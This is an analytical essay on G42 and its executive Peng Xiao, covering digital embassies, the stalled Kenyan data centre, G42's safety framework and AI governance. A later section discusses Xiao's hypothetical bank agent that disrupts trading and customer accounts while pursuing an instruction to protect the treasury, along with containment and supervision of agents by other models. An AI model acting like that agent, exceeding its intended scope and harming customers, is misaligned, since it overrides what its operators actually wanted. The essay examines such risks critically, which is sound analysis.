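Suppose a health ministry wants AI to read X-rays but its country has no suitable data centre. Its government would first sign an agreement with the UAE that keeps the patients' data and the system that processes it under the home country's law. Core42 would then use Greenshield to enforce the ministry's rules on who may log in, how the system handles the data and what records it keeps for auditors. If the work moved to another site covered by the agreement, the same rules would apply there. G42 compares this to a flag that travels with the workload.

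The idea has precedents. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of essential state registries there under Estonian control, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), and Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021. G42's proposal is more demanding because a country may never need its backup, but a hospital that relies on a remote model notices an outage at once. Competitors include Bahrain, which has a law that lets foreign law govern data in designated clouds, and Saudi Arabia, which has drafted one.

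G42 says its scheme is "emerging as the de-facto model", but its launch statement names no country that has signed up. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), published the same month, said the concept had "yet to be widely adopted".

The hardest problem is the host's physical control. A treaty can make Estonian or Kenyan law apply to a server in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE still controls the building and the electricity. In a paper, the World Economic Forum recommends that the parties log every request the host makes for access to data, rehearse moving the work elsewhere, and agree on protections in case the host's own demand surges. It also warns that unequal power between host and guest can make the problems worse. A poor country with no data centre of its own would have little leverage in a dispute and nowhere to move its work quickly. The paper treats these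 questions as open, although G42's chief strategy officer is a listed contributor.

American law raises a separate difficulty, because G42 is relying on Microsoft to help deliver the scheme. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. An agreement between the UAE and a guest country does not bind an American court. The guest could protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the keys, but a model normally has to process data unencrypted. Confidential computing, which the World Economic Forum recommends for sensitive work, reduces this exposure by processing data inside a protected part of the chip. It does not protect against a cut in service or a change in US export rules.

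### The Kenyan data centre

The best test so far of Xiao's promise on access is in Kenya. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre about 100 kilometres northwest of Nairobi to provide Microsoft's cloud services. The original target date was May 2026, but that month Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that the project was unlikely to go ahead.

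Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, saying the data centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity and that switching it on would mean cutting power to "half the country". He was describing the finished project. According to Global Finance, the first phase needed only 100 megawatts, with demand rising to 1 gigawatt at full scale, and Kenya has 3,840 megawatts installed. The first phase would have taken less than 3 per cent of capacity, so a power shortage does not fully explain why the companies never started it.

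Disagreement over payment explains more of the project's difficulties. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Microsoft and G42 had asked the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity each year. The talks broke down when the government could not give guarantees at the level Microsoft wanted. Semafor's sources said that Kenya's Treasury had withheld its approval, and that by August 2025 both sides knew the project would miss its target.

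Five months after that, Xiao told Bloomberg Television that G42 was still making progress on projects in Africa, including Kenya, "despite local challenges". He conceded that the difficulty in Africa was "commercialisation and near-term returns", which fits the dispute over payments. The Kenyan government insists it has not abandoned the project, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*. In September 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project".

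Kenya's experience closely resembles the history that Xiao said AI must not repeat. Private power companies also ask governments to guarantee payments before they build, which poor countries struggle to do. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) put Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at 0.6 per cent.

Xiao could reply that the failure strengthens the case for exporting computing from Abu Dhabi, since Kenya would need good internet connections but no new power stations for AI. This is a fair point, and importing could be cheaper for many countries. But Kenyans would still have to pay for the tokens, and the data centre, with its jobs and tax revenue, would be in the UAE.

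### A utility with values and no regulator

Electricity grids are usually regulated and often publicly owned. A regulator can limit prices and make a company connect customers who will never be profitable. American farms got electricity in large part because the federal government began lending money for rural lines in the 1930s. If unequal access is the mistake to avoid, this kind of public control and funding is the most useful lesson from electricity, and G42's account of the intelligence grid includes nothing like it. No regulator covers both Abu Dhabi and its foreign customers, and a user in Nairobi would have no say in G42's prices.

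A power company also learns little about its customers beyond how much electricity they use, whereas an AI provider may handle the content of medical records or cabinet papers. Unlike electricity, AI can also convey values, because a model's answers on religion, history or family life reflect its training data and its developer's choices. A country that imports most of its AI therefore gets answers shaped partly by foreign developers' choices.

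Xiao's answer to this last objection, which he gave at GITEX, is that the UAE is working on open models that reflect diverse cultures and values, including one that MBZUAI is training on data from around the world. A year earlier he had argued that developers cannot fix a technology's purpose in advance and that users also shape it. "We are co-creators, co-influencers of this technology," he said, according to GZERO Media (2025).

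Open models are a better answer than user influence because a country can adapt them itself. Having many users doesn't give a country that power, since the developer decides which feedback to act on. But diverse training data does not settle whose values prevail when cultures conflict, so someone at MBZUAI still has to decide how the model responds. Adapting a model also takes skilled engineers and compute, which are scarce in the countries Xiao most wants to reach.

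## Safety, regulation and international governance, 2023–2026

Xiao's concerns about AI changed between 2023 and 2026. He first worried about leaked data, then about people misusing AI, and by December 2026 he was warning that humans could lose control of it. His proposals have developed less. He wants more spending on safety, more careful developers and a global framework, but has said little about what governments should forbid.

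### Data leaks, deepfakes and a third of the money

In November 2023, Xiao called the safety of G42's systems "fairly well addressed," but he was mostly talking about data security. According to Gordon, Xiao also said that a vendor has limited accountability because it loses control once customers hold the data or models.

That fairly describes a model that customers run on their own machines. But a vendor that hosts the model can watch for abuse and cut off the customer, and any vendor can write limits into a contract. G42 itself accepted such limits a few months later, when Microsoft reportedly barred it from using Microsoft's services for surveillance.

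Xiao went much further at the GITEX fair in Dubai in October 2024, where he argued that at least a third of all AI investment should go to safety, according to Finance Middle East's *Microsoft invested in G42 for commercial opportunity, not due to government influence*. He cited the risks of deepfakes and unauthorised use, and asked for both regulation and "safety nets built into the technology itself".

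Xiao was echoing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned about AI's dangers since leaving Google in 2023. That year Hinton and other researchers proposed that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xiao's target, a third of all AI investment, is a far larger sum because most of that money goes on chips and buildings. For the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster, it would be $10 billion. Xiao may have meant something closer to Hinton's proposal. The report of his talk gives no figure for G42's own safety spending to compare with his target.

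At Davos in January 2025, Peng Xiao said that global governance should be "equitable, systematic, and coordinated across regions", according to GZERO Media. Later that year, at the Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit, he argued that users shape AI along with its developers and denied that creators "can program every intent into this technology", according to GZERO Media's *How society plays an active role in shaping the future with AI*.

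He is right that no developer can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, but that doesn't make developers less responsible for the results. Drug companies can't foresee every use of their products either, and regulators still require them to run trials and print warnings.

### The Frontier AI Safety Framework

On 6 February 2025 G42 (2025) published its Frontier AI Safety Framework, which Xiao said would ensure that "innovation moves forward with the right safeguards in place". The framework sets capability thresholds, above which a model is considered dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The two main ones concern help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. G42 promises that if a model approaches a threshold, the company will add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit its deployment. The framework has four levels of safeguards against misuse, ranging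 from basic precautions to monitoring, staged releases and tests in which specialists attack the system, and another four levels to protect the model from theft. A governance board oversees compliance and handles incidents, and G42 promises annual outside reviews and a public transparency report.

G42 deserves some credit for publishing its framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, G42 and other AI companies had promised to produce such frameworks, but eight of the twenty signatories failed to do so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In its announcement, G42 mentioned only limiting deployment, which is a weaker promise.

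The framework is also unclear about autonomy. The announcement lists "autonomous decision-making risks" among those the thresholds assess, but G42's online summary describes autonomous operation as a possible future addition. This vagueness is awkward because by December 2026 Xiao was giving most of his attention to AI systems that exceed their instructions.

The board's independence is doubtful too. All four members named in the announcement were G42 staff. Its leader, Andrew Jackson, was both G42's chief responsible AI officer and chief executive of Inception, the subsidiary that builds G42's models. He might therefore have to decide whether to hold back his own company's product. The outside reviews could correct for this if the reviewers have enough access and G42 publishes what they find.

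SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 draft the framework, later graded it along with eleven others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 weighted criteria and gave overall scores from 8 per cent, for Cohere, to 34 per cent, for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers complained that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. Even the best framework scored poorly, so having one is fairly weak evidence that a company is safe.

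There are few signs of how G42 has used the framework since. Alongside it, G42 launched a public leaderboard that measures the cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks of AI models. This is a real application, but it tests models rather than G42's own conduct. Cabral's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation* reported that the operational rollout would take no more than twelve months, so it should have finished by February 2026. The first annual review and transparency report would have been due at about the same time, but G42's summary mentions no completed report. METR, another non-profit that advised G42, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025 it showed updates to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks but none to G42's.

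### Einstein's question and the bank's agent

Xiao gave his fullest account of AI safety at GITEX on 7 December 2026. He told what he acknowledged was a legend about a young scientist who tells Albert Einstein that he has invented a substance that dissolves everything it touches. Einstein asks what he plans to keep it in. Xiao said humanity was in a similar position with AI and needed "better ways to manage and contain this very powerful form of intellect", according to Haidar (2026), in *GITEX Global 2026*.

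Xiao set two priorities, alignment and containment. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match human values and intentions. Containment, as he uses the word, means limiting what a system may do and keeping it under supervision.

Xiao gave the example, reported in Arabic by Al Bayan, of a bank that connects an advanced model to its systems. An employee tells the model to do whatever it takes to protect the treasury department. The model might then disrupt trading, account management or customer service, because nobody told it that these mattered too. Xiao concluded that organisations must define what their AI agents may do and set aside extra compute to supervise them.

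This is a good example because nobody in it is malicious and the model does not malfunction. It also shows why he wants both measures. An aligned model would infer that the employee did not want customers locked out of their accounts, and containment would prevent the model from locking them out even if it inferred otherwise. Neither is enough alone, because a bank cannot be sure that a model is aligned, and an agent with very narrow permissions may be unable to protect the treasury at all.

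Supervision has a similar difficulty. People cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so other models will have to do much of the checking. A bank must then be able to trust those models too. The request for extra compute is reasonable, but it also suits G42, which sells compute.

The Einstein story supports a stronger conclusion than Xiao drew from it. If nothing can hold a universal solvent, the inventor should not make it until he has found a container. Applied to AI, that is close to the case for a pause, which Xiao had rejected at Davos that January. He could answer that containing AI is less all-or-nothing, because a bank can restrict an agent by degrees and tighten the limits when something goes wrong. That works while the overseers can still understand and stop the system, but Xiao himself says AI is becoming harder to control.

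### Who is responsible

Xiao said at GITEX that governments can push AI adoption, while developers are responsible for designing models that humans can manage. This position is firmer than those he took in 2023, when he emphasised what vendors cannot control, and in 2025, when he emphasised the influence of users. Anadolu's *G42 Üst Yöneticisi Xiao* reports that he also praised OpenAI and Anthropic for taking self-regulation and alignment seriously, and said companies could not risk building products that might destabilise the whole banking system.

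In his own example, however, much of the responsibility lies with the bank rather than the model's developer, because the bank connected the model to its systems and decided what it could reach. A company that builds and installs agents for customers would share those decisions. G42 plans to do this on a large scale through its agent factory, so a rule that covered only model developers would not cover much of its business.

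Responsibility becomes harder to assign if models help build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Accounts of Xiao's talk differ on how far this has gone. Anadolu quotes him as saying that models already design the next models without human intervention. Al Bayan reports that he described a method that may let models design their successors with growing autonomy, and said this stage was approaching. Al Bayan's version is closer to current practice, because AI does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories but people still direct it.

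In both accounts, Xiao concludes that human oversight matters more as models take over more of the work. A flaw in one model's aims could pass into the next, and researchers may have less time and understanding to catch it. Xiao wants researchers and engineers to set the models' goals and supervise their development and release. He did not say whether they should stop if they can no longer understand how a new model was made.

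### Half for alignment

Xiao cited the model-building programme at MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university of which he is a founding trustee, as an example of a better balance between safety and capability. He said the programme divides its resources equally between aligning models with human values and making them more capable. He added that the university trains researchers to choose suitable uses for each institution and to release models responsibly.

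A half share would exceed the third Xiao called for in 2024, but the figure is hard to judge because it rests on his word and Al Bayan does not say what counts as resources. Half of the researchers is plausible, but half of the compute would be more surprising, because the initial training on huge amounts of text usually uses most of the compute and mainly adds capability.

Alignment can also mean teaching a chatbot to follow instructions politely or making a model reflect many cultures, as Xiao wants MBZUAI's model to do. Both are useful, but neither does much to stop a capable agent from wrecking a bank while protecting the treasury. A breakdown of the programme's staff, money and compute that listed oversight and control work separately would show how much of the half goes to the dangers he described.

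Reports of Peng Xiao's GITEX talk give no safety budget for G42. Even a high estimate of MBZUAI's safety spending would be little help in estimating G42's, because a university programme is small beside a 5-gigawatt campus.

### Open models are hard to contain

MBZUAI's model will be open. When G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, Xiao wrote that frontier models should have "security, trust and sovereign control designed in from the start". The National (2026) quotes him as wanting frontier open models alongside closed ones.

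Publishing a model's trained parameters is hard to combine with containment. When a company hosts a model, it can limit the model's permissions, watch what it does and shut it off. After publication, each user decides on those limits, someone with the right skills can remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model, and the developer can't recall the copies.

The summary of G42's own framework mentions open release only at the lowest of four security levels, for models with no significant security risks. As open models become capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks, G42 will have to restrict them or relax its rule. Xiao has good reason to want open models, because they give poorer countries some independence from American developers, but he has not said at what point a model would be too dangerous to publish.

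### Disaster as the route to a treaty

Xiao expects a grave incident in cybersecurity or biotechnology to make governments and companies work faster on a global governance framework. He said waiting until 2028 would be too late, which left little more than a year.

Xiao said the digital world needs rebuilding because its security depends on mathematics, and AI models now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for centuries. This argument is most convincing for encryption, which protects data only as long as certain calculations remain too hard. Many break-ins have simpler causes, such as faulty software and stolen passwords, although AI can help attackers with those too.

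Cabral (2026), in *Gitex 2026*, also reported that G42 had warned of more cybersecurity incidents in 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that attempted attacks on the UAE had already risen from about 200,000 a day to as many as 700,000, and that a wave of sophisticated attacks had targeted its financial sector that summer. The UAE's Cyber Security Council said criminals were increasingly using AI. But the war with Iran accounts for at least part of the increase, and the UAE repelled the attacks on its financial sector, so these figures are weak evidence that a catastrophe is close.

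Xiao predicted that within 12 to 24 months the UAE would probably hold clinical trials of new treatments developed with the help of AI, which he said could cut years or even decades from research. He also feared that a model capable enough in biology to help develop treatments might help someone who wants to cause harm.

The precedents for his forecast are mixed. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, on notification and assistance, by September. After Covid-19, members of the World Health Organization took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement. Agreement after a cyberattack could be harder still, because governments often suspect one another of carrying it out. If an AI treaty took as long as the pandemic agreement, a disaster in early 2027 would lead to one in 2032.

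If 2028 is too late, governments can't sensibly wait for the disaster. Xiao was making a forecast rather than recommending delay, but the reports of his talk include no rule he wanted governments to adopt before the disaster.

### A hand on the back

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, spoke at the same event and favoured much lighter regulation. Haidar reports that he compared government to a hand that can either press against a company's chest to hold it back or push it forward from behind, and said the UAE does the second. He presented the country as a testing ground for innovation, where those who act quickly have the advantage.

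Xiao and Al Olama disagree less than their tone suggests. Xiao also expects governments to promote adoption, and he leaves developers to make models manageable. Al Olama described what his government wants for businesses in the UAE, while Xiao was talking about dangers that cross borders. But if the state promotes adoption and developers regulate themselves, nobody in the UAE is responsible for stopping a company that moves too fast. Even under a global framework, national authorities would still have to inspect laboratories and punish violations.

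Xiao is better placed than most executives to influence AI regulation, because he sits on the council that develops Abu Dhabi's AI policy. In 2024 he called for regulation to protect against misuse. His appeal for global rules would be more convincing if he made a specific proposal for binding rules in Abu Dhabi.

### Who would write the rules, and would they limit compute?

Xiao has not said who should write a global framework. By the time of his talk, governments had agreed on very little. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a conflict, but it does not limit what either country may build. The dialogue falls well short of the governance "coordinated across regions" that Xiao asked for in 2025, because it excludes the UAE and the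 Global South.

He has been no clearer about what a framework should regulate. Rules for model developers would mainly affect a few American and Chinese companies. Rules for the use of AI would apply to G42's agents and its government customers. Limits on compute would affect G42 most directly, and they may be the easiest to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can count chips. G42 is developing some of the tools for such checks in the system that tracks its American chips, though it designed that system to enforce export controls.

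His record suggests he would oppose a general limit on compute. In 2024 he put the world's data-centre capacity at about 60 gigawatts and said at least 500 would be needed to bring AI to everyone. At GITEX in 2026 he rejected doubts about data centres and said fear of losing jobs was feeding opposition to them in some markets. His main argument against a pause has been that rivals would carry on. This is a strong objection to pausing alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that also binds rivals and lets each side verify what the others do.

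Peng Xiao should find it easier to accept a limit on training alone. If he is right that just running existing models would take more compute than the world has, G42 could fill its data centres even if frontier training were halted. A halt would also slow the AI self-improvement that worries him. Inspectors would still need a way to tell training from inference, since the same chips can do both. A halt also wouldn't make the bank's agent safe, because existing models can misread an instruction too.
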